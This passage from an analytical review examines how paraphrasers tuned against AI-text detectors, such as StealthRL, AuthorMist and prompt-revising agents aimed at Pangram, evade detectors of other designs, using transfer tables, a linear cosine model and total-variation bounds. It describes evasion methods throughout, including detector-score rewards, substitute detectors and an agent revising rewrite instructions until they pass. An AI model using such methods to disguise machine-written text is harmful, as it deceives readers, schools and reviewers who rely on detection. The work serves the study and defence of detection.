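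$$f \cdot m(f) \le 1 - \mathrm{AUC}.$$

With an AUC of 0.99, a threshold that flags 5% of human reviews can miss at most 20% of the rewritten ones, and a threshold that flags 10% can miss at most 10%. A threshold that flags only 1% of human reviews could miss all of the rewritten ones.

The threshold in the attack test seems to have been even stricter than that. In the separate accuracy test, the classifier missed at most 0.2% of untouched AI reviews at a target false positive rate of 1%, and between 1% and 7% at a target of 0.1%. Its 3% miss rate before the attack suggests a threshold that flags roughly one human review in a thousand, assuming the reviews in the two tests were similar. A looser threshold would recover some of the lost 41%, but the results don't show how much at a 1% false positive rate.

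This classifier also missed 53% of AuthorMist's rewrites and 40% of StealthRL's, again with an AUC of about 0.99. Neither paraphraser was tuned against the MAGE classifier, so the drop in scores isn't specific to one tuning detector.

The general-purpose detectors did much worse on the same reviews. After the MAGE-tuned policy's rewrite, RADAR's AUC was within 0.07 of chance and Binoculars' was within 0.06, so changing the threshold would not help either detector much.

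Wang and colleagues think the peer-review classifier uses review-specific signals that a policy tuned against other detectors doesn't fully remove. That seems reasonable, but they didn't tune a policy against this classifier, so its AUC of 0.99 shows only that it resists attacks designed for other detectors.

### When tuning backfires

Rewording alone can make text easier to detect, as T5's paraphrases did on RAID. Rivera Soto and colleagues saw the same with TinyStyler, a paraphraser that imitates the style of sample texts without using detector scores. Its rewrites raised Binoculars' AUC from 0.79 to 0.92 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.71 to 0.89.

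Surprisingly, AuthorMist's GPTZero-tuned policy made texts easier for OpenAI's detector to catch. The detector missed all the original texts but only 19% of the rewritten ones, and its AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.98. But its AUC was also 0.99 on texts rewritten by DIPPER and 0.95 on those rewritten by the paraphraser without feedback. Rewording alone was enough to make the texts recognisable to this detector, so tuning against GPTZero wasn't the main cause.

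By contrast, StealthRL made text much easier for RADAR to catch. Wang and colleagues found that RADAR missed 28% of the original MAGE texts, 26% of the plain paraphrases and only 1% of StealthRL's rewrites. RADAR's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.98, assuming both values are above 0.5. Plain paraphrasing made almost no difference, so the change came from the tuned policy.

The table gives RADAR's miss rates on all five samples. The last column is for a policy tuned against the MAGE classifier using a fixed sum of evasion and similarity, with the higher similarity weight.

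| Corpus | Original | Plain paraphrase | StealthRL | Fixed sum, higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 28% | 26% | 1% | 10% |
| M4 | 36% | 38% | 2% | 18% |
| RAID, sample 1 | 10% | 35% | 22% | 20% |
| RAID, sample 2 | 44% | 72% | 26% | – |
| Peer reviews | 10% | 53% | 43% | 52% |

StealthRL's paraphrases were easier for RADAR to catch than plain paraphrases on all five samples. They were also easier to catch than the original texts on three samples, but harder on the first RAID sample and the peer reviews. On those two samples, plain paraphrasing made the texts harder to catch, and tuning undid part of that gain.

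The threshold doesn't explain this result. Wang and colleagues also measured the miss rate on the second RAID sample at a 1% false positive rate. It was 63% for the originals, 84% for plain paraphrases and 34% for StealthRL's rewrites.

Ranganath and Ramesh couldn't have noticed this because they didn't test RADAR. Binoculars, which they held out, missed 99% of the same rewrites of MAGE texts in Wang and colleagues' test. StealthRL would have looked like a failure if RADAR had been the only held-out detector.

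One possible cause is that StealthRL sometimes shortens texts drastically. Wang and colleagues print its rewrite of a five-sentence news item about a rower whom Snoop Dogg mistakenly congratulated on an Olympic gold medal. The rewrite keeps only the first sentence, about how she paid for her trip and where she finished, and omits the story about the congratulations.

If RADAR often had to compare single sentences with full-length human passages, length alone might have helped it tell them apart. One example isn't enough to tell how common this was, and Wang and colleagues list output length as a metric but don't report it in their tables. Ranganath and Ramesh's printed examples are roughly full length.

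Two other details make frequent shortening more plausible. Ranganath and Ramesh count a rewrite as valid if it has at least ten words and is no more than three times as long as the original, so a text cut to one sentence can pass. Shortening would also help explain StealthRL's low score on their test of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, since a shortened text can't imply the details it leaves out.

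Poor writing is another possible cause. In the evaluation by Wang and colleagues, a language model gave StealthRL's rewrites 2.94 out of 5 for preserving meaning and gave plain paraphrases 4.96. The rewrites had a perplexity of 62, compared with 16 for the paraphrases. Text this unusual could evade a detector based on predictable wording and still be flagged by RADAR, which was trained on labelled examples.

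But tuning can backfire without either cause. The rewrites from the policy in the last column of the table had a meaning rating of 4.90 and a perplexity of 18, so they were probably not severely shortened or garbled. RADAR still missed only 10% of that policy's rewrites of MAGE texts, compared with 26% of plain paraphrases. Tuning against the same detector with a medium weight on similarity produced a policy whose rewrites RADAR missed 45% of the time.

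Some of that 35-point spread may be chance variation between training runs. Even so, knowing that a policy was tuned against the MAGE classifier isn't enough to predict whether its output will be harder or easier for RADAR to detect.

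## Why would detectors built differently fail on the same text?

Detectors built differently probably fail on the same text because they rely on some of the same features of machine text, above all its predictable wording. They don't rely on all the same features, so a paraphraser can evade one detector while making the text easier for another to catch.

Cheng and colleagues think good detectors converge on the same model of human writing, so text that evades one becomes more like what they all classify as human. Ranganath and Ramesh attribute the failures to surface cues that detectors share, such as predictability. Detectors might also have the same weaknesses because their training texts or base models overlap, or the paraphraser might be newer than the models whose text the detectors learned to recognise. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different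 patterns of transfer.

### Two detectors as two directions

A simple model shows when evasion should carry over from one detector to another. It represents each text as a vector $x$ of two numbers, one for how predictable the wording is and one for how uniform the sentence lengths are. A linear detector multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Detectors A and B have weight vectors $a$ and $b$, both scaled to length 1, so their scores are $a \cdot x$ and $b \cdot x$.

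The most direct way to lower A's score by $d$ is to move the text a distance $d$ against A's weights, from $x$ to $x - d\,a$. The effect on B is

$$b \cdot (x - d\,a) - b \cdot x = -d\,(a \cdot b) = -d\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. The cosine is 1 if the detectors weigh everything identically, 0 if they have nothing in common, and negative if they pull in opposite directions.

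Suppose A measures only predictability, so $a = (1, 0)$, and the text starts at $(3, 1)$. A shift of $d = 2$ moves it to $(1, 1)$ and lowers A's score from 3 to 1. The table shows how this shift affects three versions of B.

| Weights of B | Cosine | B's score before | B's score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.2 | +1.2 |

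In the first row, the evasion transfers to B at 60% of its strength against A. In the second, the rewrite has no effect on B's score. In the third, B counts unpredictable wording as a sign of machine text, so the rewrite that evades A makes B more likely to flag the text.

A real policy can also change features that A ignores, because doing so doesn't lower its reward. If the rewrite also makes sentence lengths more uniform, ending at $(1, 3)$, A's score is still 1, but the score from the B in the first row rises to 3.0, above the 2.6 for the original text. Tuning against A can therefore raise B's score even when the cosine is positive. This may be why policies tuned against the same MAGE classifier had such different effects on RADAR.

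Under this model, transfer should also be symmetric, since the angle from A to B is the angle from B to A. The results from Cheng and colleagues don't look symmetric, since guidance from the larger RoBERTa detector hurt the smaller one much more than guidance from the smaller one hurt the larger. This doesn't rule out the model, because an AUC is not a raw score and one search may have moved the text further than the other. But real detectors also aren't linear, and the angle between two of them can change from text to text.

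### Earlier work on adversarial examples

Researchers met the same puzzle years earlier with adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a classifier go wrong. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that examples made to fool one classifier often fooled others of a quite different kind, such as decision trees and neural networks.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that a model usually has many independent directions in which a small change fools it, and that two models share a good part of them. They also constructed cases where adversarial examples do not transfer, so being good at the same task does not guarantee that two classifiers will be fooled by the same changes.

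The cosine in the linear model is close to a quantity in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019), which measures how well two models' gradients line up. For a classifier that isn't linear, the gradient is used in place of the linear model's weights, because it gives the direction in which the score changes fastest at a particular input. Demontis and colleagues found that transfer depends on this alignment, on how sensitive the target is to small changes, and on how complex the substitute model is.

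Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a reason for the alignment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that training data contain patterns that predict the right label but are easy to disturb. Any classifier trained on similar data will pick up similar patterns, so disturbing them makes every such classifier less accurate.

This work applies only loosely to AI-text detectors. Most of it concerned images and changes too small for people to notice, whereas a paraphrase replaces most of the words. The zero-shot detectors also never trained on labelled examples, so they can't have learned fragile patterns from them. But the idea that transfer depends on the particular pair of models still applies.

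### Do good detectors agree about human writing?

Cheng and colleagues argue that good detectors converge because they have to avoid false positives, which requires learning what human writing looks like. There is only one body of human writing to learn, so good detectors should end up with similar models of it. A paraphraser that evades one of them would then be producing text closer to human writing, which the others should also classify as human.

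There is a gap in this argument, because a supervised detector learns a comparison between human and machine text. Suppose some phrase appears in 2% of human texts, 1% of GPT-2 texts and 10% of texts from a newer model. If a detector trained on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts sees only that phrase, the best estimate it can give that the text is machine-written is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.02} = 33\%.$$

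For a detector trained on the newer model, the same calculation gives 0.10/0.12, or 83%. The two detectors give opposite verdicts even though they share the same estimate of how often people use the phrase. Even if their models of all human writing were exactly the same, the detectors could still give different results.

A second problem is that the lowest possible score is lower than a typical human score. A search that always picks the lowest-scoring word, or training with a reward that keeps rising as the score falls, doesn't stop once the text looks ordinary. It should continue towards text that the detector rates as more human than typical human writing.

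The detectors that guided the search rated the paraphrases as more human than the human texts. If the paraphrases had blended in with human writing, the AUC would have been near 0.5. Instead, the larger RoBERTa detector's AUC dropped to 0.147 when it guided the search, and the smaller one's dropped to 0.110 under its own guidance. Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, which were not used in the search, also rated the paraphrases as slightly more human than the human texts. Across the four guidance detectors, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was between 0.301 and 0.480, and GLTR's was between 0.338 and 0.481.

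Specialisation and backfiring are even harder to reconcile with full convergence. If the MAGE classifier and RADAR had learned the same model of human writing, policies tuned against them should have been nearly interchangeable, and StealthRL should not have made text easier for RADAR to detect.

Good detectors may well use some of the same differences between machine and human text. All of Cheng and colleagues' transfer results went in the same direction, which would be odd if their detectors had nothing in common. But the overlap is too small for evading one detector to guarantee evading the others.

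### A limit on every detector

All detectors must fail, whatever their design, when machine text is nearly indistinguishable from human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* makes this precise using the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two sources assign to each possible text. It ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

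For a small example, sort texts by whether their sentences are mostly short, medium or long, and ignore everything else.

| Source | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Machine | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Machine, rewritten | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The first two rows differ by 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, so the TV between human and machine text is 0.30. A detector that treats long sentences as a sign of machine text flags 50% of machine texts and 20% of human texts. The gap between its true and false positive rates is also 0.30, which is the largest gap any rule based on sentence length can achieve, because no rule's gap can exceed the TV.

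The AUC bound follows from this. At a false positive rate of $f$, the true positive rate can't exceed $f + \mathrm{TV}$, and it can't exceed 1 either. The area under that ceiling, taken over all values of $f$, is

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
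| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The right-hand column sets the stricter requirement. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. This limit depends only on the texts, so it applies to any supervised or zero-shot detector, including future ones. If paraphrasers could bring TV down to 0.1, their output would evade every detector, even if the detectors shared no cues.

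The reverse doesn't hold, because a detector that ignores part of the evidence can fail completely on text that is moving away from human writing. In the last row of the sentence-length table, a paraphraser has turned every long-sentence text into a medium one, so the detector that flags long sentences catches nothing. But the TV from human writing has risen from 0.30 to 0.50, and a detector that flags medium sentences would catch 80% of the rewritten texts, though it would also flag 30% of human ones.

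### How far evasive text is from human writing

The bound can also run backwards. Solving it for TV gives the smallest distance that is compatible with a given AUC:

$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2\,(1 - \mathrm{AUC})}.$$

Separation in the reverse direction is also evidence of distance, so when the AUC is below 0.5, the formula uses one minus the AUC. The next table applies the formula to StealthRL's rewrites of MAGE texts. The first four AUCs come from Ranganath and Ramesh. RADAR's comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran the same attack on their own sample.

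| Detector | AUC on StealthRL's rewrites | Smallest possible TV |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.691 | 0.21 |
| MAGE classifier | 0.891 | 0.53 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.089 | 0.58 |
| Binoculars | 0.055 | 0.67 |
| RADAR | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Each row gives a minimum distance from human writing for roughly the same kind of text, so the largest minimum is the one that counts. The rewrites are at least 0.67 from human writing when measured with Binoculars and at least 0.80 with RADAR. These are estimates from samples, but they aren't close to zero. A policy that got nearly every text past three detectors at a 1% false positive rate still produced text that is easy to tell from human writing.

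Ranganath and Ramesh describe the rewritten texts as statistically indistinguishable from human writing to the detector, but these AUCs show that this is true only at one strict threshold.

The guided paraphrases from Cheng and colleagues are better written, and their minimum distance from human text is smaller. When the MAGE classifier guided the search, its own AUC fell to 0.518. That score alone would be consistent with almost no difference from human text. But RADAR had an AUC of 0.807 on the same paraphrases, so the total variation distance must be at least 0.38. The minimum is as high or higher when any of the other three detectors guided the search.

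None of this shows whether tuning moved the text closer to human writing or further away. The MAGE classifier's AUC of 0.983 implies a distance of at least 0.82 between the original MAGE texts and human writing. A lower minimum after the attack may only mean that these detectors pick up less of the difference.

It is also unclear how fast ordinary machine text is approaching human text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* estimates the total variation (TV) distance between WebText and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and finds that it shrinks as the model grows. Estimating probabilities for whole texts is infeasible, so the paper sorts the vocabulary into five groups and compares sequences of groups. This loss of detail can make two sources look more alike, but never less. The larger models may therefore have matched the sequences of groups in human text while still differing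 in their choice of words.

In at least one setting, the gap between human and AI text was still very wide with much stronger models. Wang and colleagues' peer-review classifier separated reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude from human ones well enough to imply a TV of about 0.99. After the MAGE-tuned policy rewrote such reviews, the classifier still had an AUC of about 0.99, which implies a TV of at least 0.86. There is a real limit on detection, but these detectors fail long before they reach it.

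### Predictable wording as a shared cue

Ranganath and Ramesh say that detectors depend on surface statistics such as token frequencies, perplexity and the geometry of embeddings, and that paraphrasing disturbs all of these statistics. They infer this from the transfer itself and don't test it separately. If they are right, detectors that depend on the same statistic should succeed and fail together, which can be checked against other results.

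Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT compute similar statistics, and they gave similar results on the same texts. Wang and colleagues ran both on the original MAGE texts and on rewrites by ten methods, some tuned and some not. The distance of the AUC from 0.5 ranged from 0.03 to 0.45 across these eleven sets of texts, but on any one set the two detectors' distances differed by at most 0.05. On M4, they differed by at most 0.08.

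In the same experiments, Binoculars missed 20% of the MAGE texts altered with look-alike characters, while Fast-DetectGPT missed 99%. So even closely related detectors can give very different results on text that is strange enough, though this attack isn't paraphrasing and a person would soon notice it.

Predictability can also explain some of the transfer from supervised detectors to zero-shot ones. The MAGE classifier tended to mistake predictable human texts for machine ones, so it must respond to predictability or something correlated with it. A search that lowers its score would then favour less predictable words, which also lower Fast-DetectGPT's score.

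But the MAGE classifier must also use something besides predictability, because StealthRL's unpredictable rewrites reversed the rankings of both zero-shot detectors but not MAGE's.

*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) provides more evidence that the cues differ. The benchmark starts from 16,233 short human texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the machine-written counterparts, which were then paraphrased up to three times without detector feedback. The table gives each detector's AUC against human text when it judged one text at a time.

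| Detector | Machine text | After three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.793 | 0.797 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Binoculars | 0.579 | 0.428 |
| GLTR | 0.480 | 0.488 |

Repeated paraphrasing removed more than half of Fast-DetectGPT's already modest advantage over chance and had no visible effect on RADAR. RADAR's AUC was higher when Zha and colleagues presented texts in pairs, and it also barely changed with paraphrasing, going from 0.910 to 0.909. Three rewrites removed much of what Fast-DetectGPT measures but left something that RADAR recognises. RADAR was trained on paraphrased text, so this is perhaps what one would hope for. RADAR is still not safe to rely on, because even with paired texts it caught only 14% of those paraphrased three times, at a 1% false positive rate.

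Zha and colleagues conclude that repeated paraphrasing shifts a text's meaning but preserves its "generation patterns" (habits of vocabulary, syntax and style). They paraphrased human texts ten times and tracked the results in an embedding space. The distance from the human originals grew from 0.085 to 0.134, while the distance from a set of machine texts stayed at about 0.698. They had expected the paraphrases to become more human-like, but rejected that idea.

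The constant distance is weak evidence that style is preserved. In their other experiment, human and machine texts with the same content were only 0.195 apart, so 0.698 looks more like the distance between texts on different subjects, which would stay constant however the style changed. As further evidence, they note that a language model's internal states moved less between rounds than the embeddings did, but distances in two different spaces aren't on the same scale.

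RADAR's results support the conclusion better, but they also suggest a limit to it. RADAR was much worse at distinguishing paraphrased machine text from human text that a language model had paraphrased, with an AUC of 0.633. Paraphrasing seems to leave mostly signs that a model wrote the final wording, and fewer signs of who wrote the original.

### Is the paraphraser just too new?

Most of these detectors were trained on text from older models, and people now paraphrase with newer ones. A rewrite might evade all the detectors because it is unlike anything in their training data, and the tuning may contribute little.

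This can't explain transfer as defined here. The plain paraphrase usually comes from the same model as the tuned one, before tuning, so any effect of the model's age is already in the baseline. It could still explain much of the total fall in detection. Two experiments on MAGE texts give the AUC before and after a plain paraphrase by a fairly recent model:

| Detector | Rewritten by LLaMA-3 8B | Rewritten by Qwen3 4B |
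|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.789 → 0.794 | 0.806 → 0.778 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 0.745 → 0.762 | – |
| MAGE classifier | 0.975 → 0.970 | 0.983 → 0.973 |
| RADAR | 0.767 → 0.881 | – |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.666 → 0.873 | 0.661 → 0.588 |
| GLTR | 0.726 → 0.782 | – |
| Binoculars | – | 0.705 → 0.593 |

Cheng and colleagues paraphrased with LLaMA-3, which made the texts easier for five of the six detectors to rank correctly. They point out that it is a better model than many of those that wrote the MAGE texts, and its rewrites were more predictable. A newer model can bring text closer to what a zero-shot detector flags. But Ranganath and Ramesh used Qwen3, which is newer still, and it lowered all four AUCs, so the explanation may hold for only some paraphrasers. Two paraphrasers aren't enough to show whether a model's age matters.

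Untuned rewriting can also lower detection without a newer model. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* reports a test in which the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 repeatedly paraphrased news text written by a larger Llama-2 model. After five rounds, a simple cut-off on the text's probability caught 48% of it at a 1% false positive rate, down from 99%. The MAGE classifier's detection rate fell only from 46% to 42%. Here too, the detector that relies only on probability lost far more, which fits the shared-cue explanation better than the idea that every old detector fails on unfamiliar text.

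### Overlapping corpora and base models

Detectors built differently may fail on the same text because they rely on the same language model. Ranganath and Ramesh tuned their paraphraser against a RoBERTa detector trained to recognise GPT-2's output, and the version of Binoculars they held out compares two GPT-2 models. Evasion might therefore transfer from one to the other. The MAGE classifier, which was trained on text from 27 models, kept much more of its ranking ability, which fits this explanation. But MAGE was also the strongest detector to begin with, and the paraphraser was also tuned against Fast-DetectGPT, which computes a statistic much like Binoculars', so that similarity might explain the transfer instead. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

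Other results show that a common base model is neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer. RADAR shares its base model with the larger RoBERTa detector, yet StealthRL, which Ranganath and Ramesh tuned partly against RoBERTa, backfired on RADAR. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, guidance from the larger RoBERTa detector carried over very well to Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a different base model.

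Evasion does seem to transfer better between similar detectors, as the clusters of related detectors in Nicks and colleagues' results suggested. The extreme case is a substitute deliberately built to behave like the target. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GradEscape* for an attacker who can see a detector's outputs but not its internals. They trained a substitute to reproduce those outputs, then tuned a paraphraser against it. The paraphraser's evasion rates on the real detector were about 90% of those achieved with full knowledge of the target.

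This is roughly what one would expect from the linear model, where copying a detector's answers pushes the cosine towards 1. Meng and colleagues trace the weakness to differences in style within the training data. A classifier can use these differences as a shortcut, and a rewrite that changes the style will then fool it. Two corpora with similar style differences could produce detectors with the same weakness even if the corpora shared no text.

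That would make the style of the training texts more important than the detector's network, which is plausible, but the substitute experiment doesn't show it. The substitute was designed to resemble its target in both its network and its answers, so the experiment's 90% figure can't be used to predict how well evasion carries over between detectors built by separate teams from different data.

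## Do hardened and commercial detectors withstand paraphrasers tuned against others?

Some hardened and commercial detectors partly withstand these paraphrasers. RADAR, which was trained alongside a paraphraser trained to evade it, holds up well against some rewrites and badly against others. One paraphraser tuned on open detectors had little success against two leading commercial services, but when researchers optimised rewrites against one of those services, Pangram, most of the rewrites evaded it. Evidence on commercial detectors is limited because most tests used text that hadn't been tuned against any detector.

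### How RADAR trains

RADAR's training is a contest between two models. The paraphraser starts as T5-large and the detector as RoBERTa-large. Hu and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. They take some human documents and the machine continuations of their openings, and the paraphraser rewrites the machine texts.
2. The detector scores the rewrites. The reward is $1 - p(y)$, the same evasion reward that later methods use.
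3. The paraphraser's weights move towards the rewrites with higher rewards. A small bonus for varied output keeps it from settling on one trick too early.
4. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the new rewrites.

The detector's loss in the last step is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\log\bigl(1-p(h)\bigr) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log p(m) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log p(y),$$

where $h$ is a human text, $m$ a machine text and $y$ the rewrite of $m$. There are two machine texts for every human one, so Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 to balance them.

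Suppose the detector assigns a human text a 0.10 probability of being machine-written, a machine text 0.90, and a rewrite of that machine text 0.30. The three terms of the detector's loss are then 0.11, 0.05 and 0.60. The rewrite accounts for about four fifths of the loss, so the update mostly trains the detector to recognise that kind of rewrite. The paraphraser then has to produce a different kind to evade detection.

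The paraphraser's reward has no term for preserving meaning, so the detector may have been trained partly on rewrites that no user would want. Also, somewhat oddly, Hu and colleagues kept the version of the detector with the best AUC on a validation set that, in their algorithm, contains human texts and original machine texts but no rewrites.

### What the 2023 test covered

Hu and colleagues tested RADAR on news, encyclopedia passages, stories and essays by non-native English speakers. They paraphrased the machine texts once with RADAR's own paraphraser and once with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they had not used in training. The table gives the average AUC for RADAR and four of the detectors they compared it with.

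| Detector | Original | RADAR's paraphraser | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI) | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Log-probability | 0.887 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that paraphrasing doesn't weaken RADAR, and that it beats the best existing detector, entropy, by 31.64% on text paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo. That is a relative gain, from 0.651 to 0.857. On unparaphrased text, RADAR was slightly worse than several simpler detectors, which they describe as a trade-off for robustness.

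The middle column is also an early transfer test, although the paper doesn't present it as one. The paraphraser had learned only from RADAR's scores, yet it reversed the ranking of the log-probability and log-rank detectors. RoBERTa's performance fell much less. Without results for the untuned T5-large, we can't tell how much of this came from the tuning.

Neither set of rewrites is a hard test of RADAR. RADAR had trained against the paraphraser that wrote one set, and nobody had tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote the other, against any detector. A harder test would be to train a new paraphraser against the finished detector. When Wang and colleagues did this three years later, RADAR's AUC on RAID ended up close to chance.

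This fits the linear model from the previous section. Adversarial training corrects the detector's weights in the directions that its paraphraser explored, but a different paraphraser may explore others. The paper's acknowledgements also hint at this, since they thank two people for supplying examples that weaken RADAR.

Individual results varied around the averages. On the non-native speakers' essays, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered RADAR's AUC from 0.820 to 0.763, though that set had only 90 human texts. On text by GPT-4, only three of the eight RADAR detectors had an AUC above 0.8. Detectors trained the same way can therefore be of quite different quality, depending on which language model supplied the machine text for training. One of the three authors works at IBM Research, where colleagues built a public demo of RADAR.

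### Commercial detectors on untuned text

Commercial detectors are much better than the open ones at recognising ordinary machine text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with the smaller version of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. The test set paired 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from short product reviews to excerpts from novels, with matching passages written by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

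Jabarian and Imas first set thresholds that flagged at most 0.5% of human passages. Pangram then missed no more than 0.35% of any model's texts, while Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, depending on the model. GPTZero missed everything because it flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold tried between 0.1 and 0.9, so only a threshold that flags nothing could meet the limit. When they relaxed the limit to 1%, GPTZero missed at most 2.9%.

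Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest. Pangram, which has an obvious interest in the result, quotes the study in *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* as evidence of how much detection has improved.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the same three services, in versions available in June 2026, against a simple way of changing the style. It gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in that author's style. For comparison, it had the same models write on the same subjects from a prompt of a few words. Epoch AI didn't tune any of this text against a detector or test paraphrasing tools.

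| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine text missed | Style imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports an average miss rate of 13% for imitations. Scientific writing was by far the hardest genre, where detectors missed 24% to 29% of imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini.

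Some of these misses are partial. Pangram and GPTZero can label a passage as a mixture of human and machine writing, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a detection lowers their miss rates to 6.1% and 8.8%. The false positive rates of zero are also uncertain. Zero errors in 495 independent passages would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and these passages came from only 99 authors, so the uncertainty may be larger.

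Xu, Zhong and colleagues, in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found a larger failure that also involved no tuning against detectors. A base model is a language model before the extra training that turns it into an assistant. They had the base and assistant versions of Llama-3 8B each continue human-written text from its first sentence. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations an average human probability of 96.7%, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. The assistant's continuations averaged 30.3% on GPTZero and 17.1% on Pangram.

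Xu and colleagues infer that these detectors respond largely to traces of assistant training. That would explain why they do so well on ordinary chatbot output, and it would mean that a rewrite can evade them by removing those traces, regardless of how it affects the features that open detectors measure. However, the base model was writing continuations rather than paraphrases, so it had no particular content to preserve.

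New models can also cause a detector to fail temporarily. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram labelled only 34% of its scientific abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time, perhaps on longer texts or with different prompts. A new version of Pangram in May did much better on the abstracts. Any result for a commercial detector therefore applies to one version, which the company can replace without notice.

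### A commercial rewriting tool

Jabarian and Imas also ran all their machine passages through a commercial tool marketed as making AI text look human, then scored the results. The averages below weight every passage equally, and the last column gives the range across genres and source models.

| Detector | Missed before | Missed after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0–5% |
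| Originality.ai | 0.5% | 4.7% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 1.4% | 56% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, base) | 14% | 50% | 15–95% |

GPTZero and Originality.ai look about equally good on the original passages, but the tool evaded GPTZero more than half the time and Originality.ai about 5% of the time. A detector's performance on the original passages was a poor predictor of its performance on the rewrites. RoBERTa's row is weak evidence either way, because it flagged 57% of the human passages at the thresholds used for the first column.

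Jabarian and Imas call Pangram's performance largely robust to such tools, which is fair for this tool. But they don't say which detector, if any, the tool's makers tuned it against. If the makers used GPTZero's scores, GPTZero's result would reflect a direct attack and Pangram's a failed transfer. If they used no detector, the table wouldn't test transfer at all. The paper also doesn't include a plain paraphrase for comparison or state the false positive rate behind the second column.

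The rewriting sometimes introduced factual errors. One printed example is about a bill on cultural training that failed in North Dakota's senate, but the rewrite attributes the failure to "a recent court loss". Jabarian and Imas didn't measure how often this happened, so some of the texts that evaded detection may be useless as paraphrases.

### Text tuned against open detectors

The most direct evidence on transfer to current commercial detectors is a comparison by Xu and colleagues. They ran StealthRL, which had been trained against two open detectors, on 256 machine-written passages from RAID and MAGE. GPTZero and Pangram then scored the rewrites, and GPT-5-nano rated how well they kept the meaning.

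Neither StealthRL nor a plain paraphrase achieved a useful combination of evasion and preserved meaning on either commercial service. DIPPER, a paraphraser trained without any detector feedback, did better than both, even though StealthRL had evaded three open detectors almost completely.

This counts against the idea that evading a few open detectors means evading all good ones, but it comes from only one policy and a small sample. The verdict is also about the trade-off between evading detection and preserving meaning, so StealthRL may have got some texts past the detectors by changing their meaning. Xu and colleagues report the average probability that a text is human instead of detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so the result is hard to compare with the earlier ones.

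Older versions of commercial detectors were sometimes less resistant. In 2024, Nicks and colleagues tuned a generator against the larger RoBERTa detector, and it also made Originality.ai considerably less effective. Commercial detectors may have improved since then, or StealthRL may be a weaker attack on them. Nobody seems to have tested the same policy against both the old and the new versions.

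Such tests are scarce partly because they are expensive. Xu and colleagues estimate that their scoring would have cost about $6,000 at GPTZero's list price and $5,000 at Pangram's. Both companies gave them credits, and Pangram also gave credits to Ren and colleagues. The credits are a reason for caution about favourable findings, but both papers report serious failures by the companies' products.

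### Text tuned against Pangram

Pangram did much worse when it was the target. Ren and colleagues had an AI agent repeatedly revise the instructions for rewriting scientific abstracts, based on Pangram's verdicts, until the rewrites consistently passed. The agent changed only the instructions, not the rewriting model's weights, but the detector's output guided the revisions as it guides training in policy tuning.

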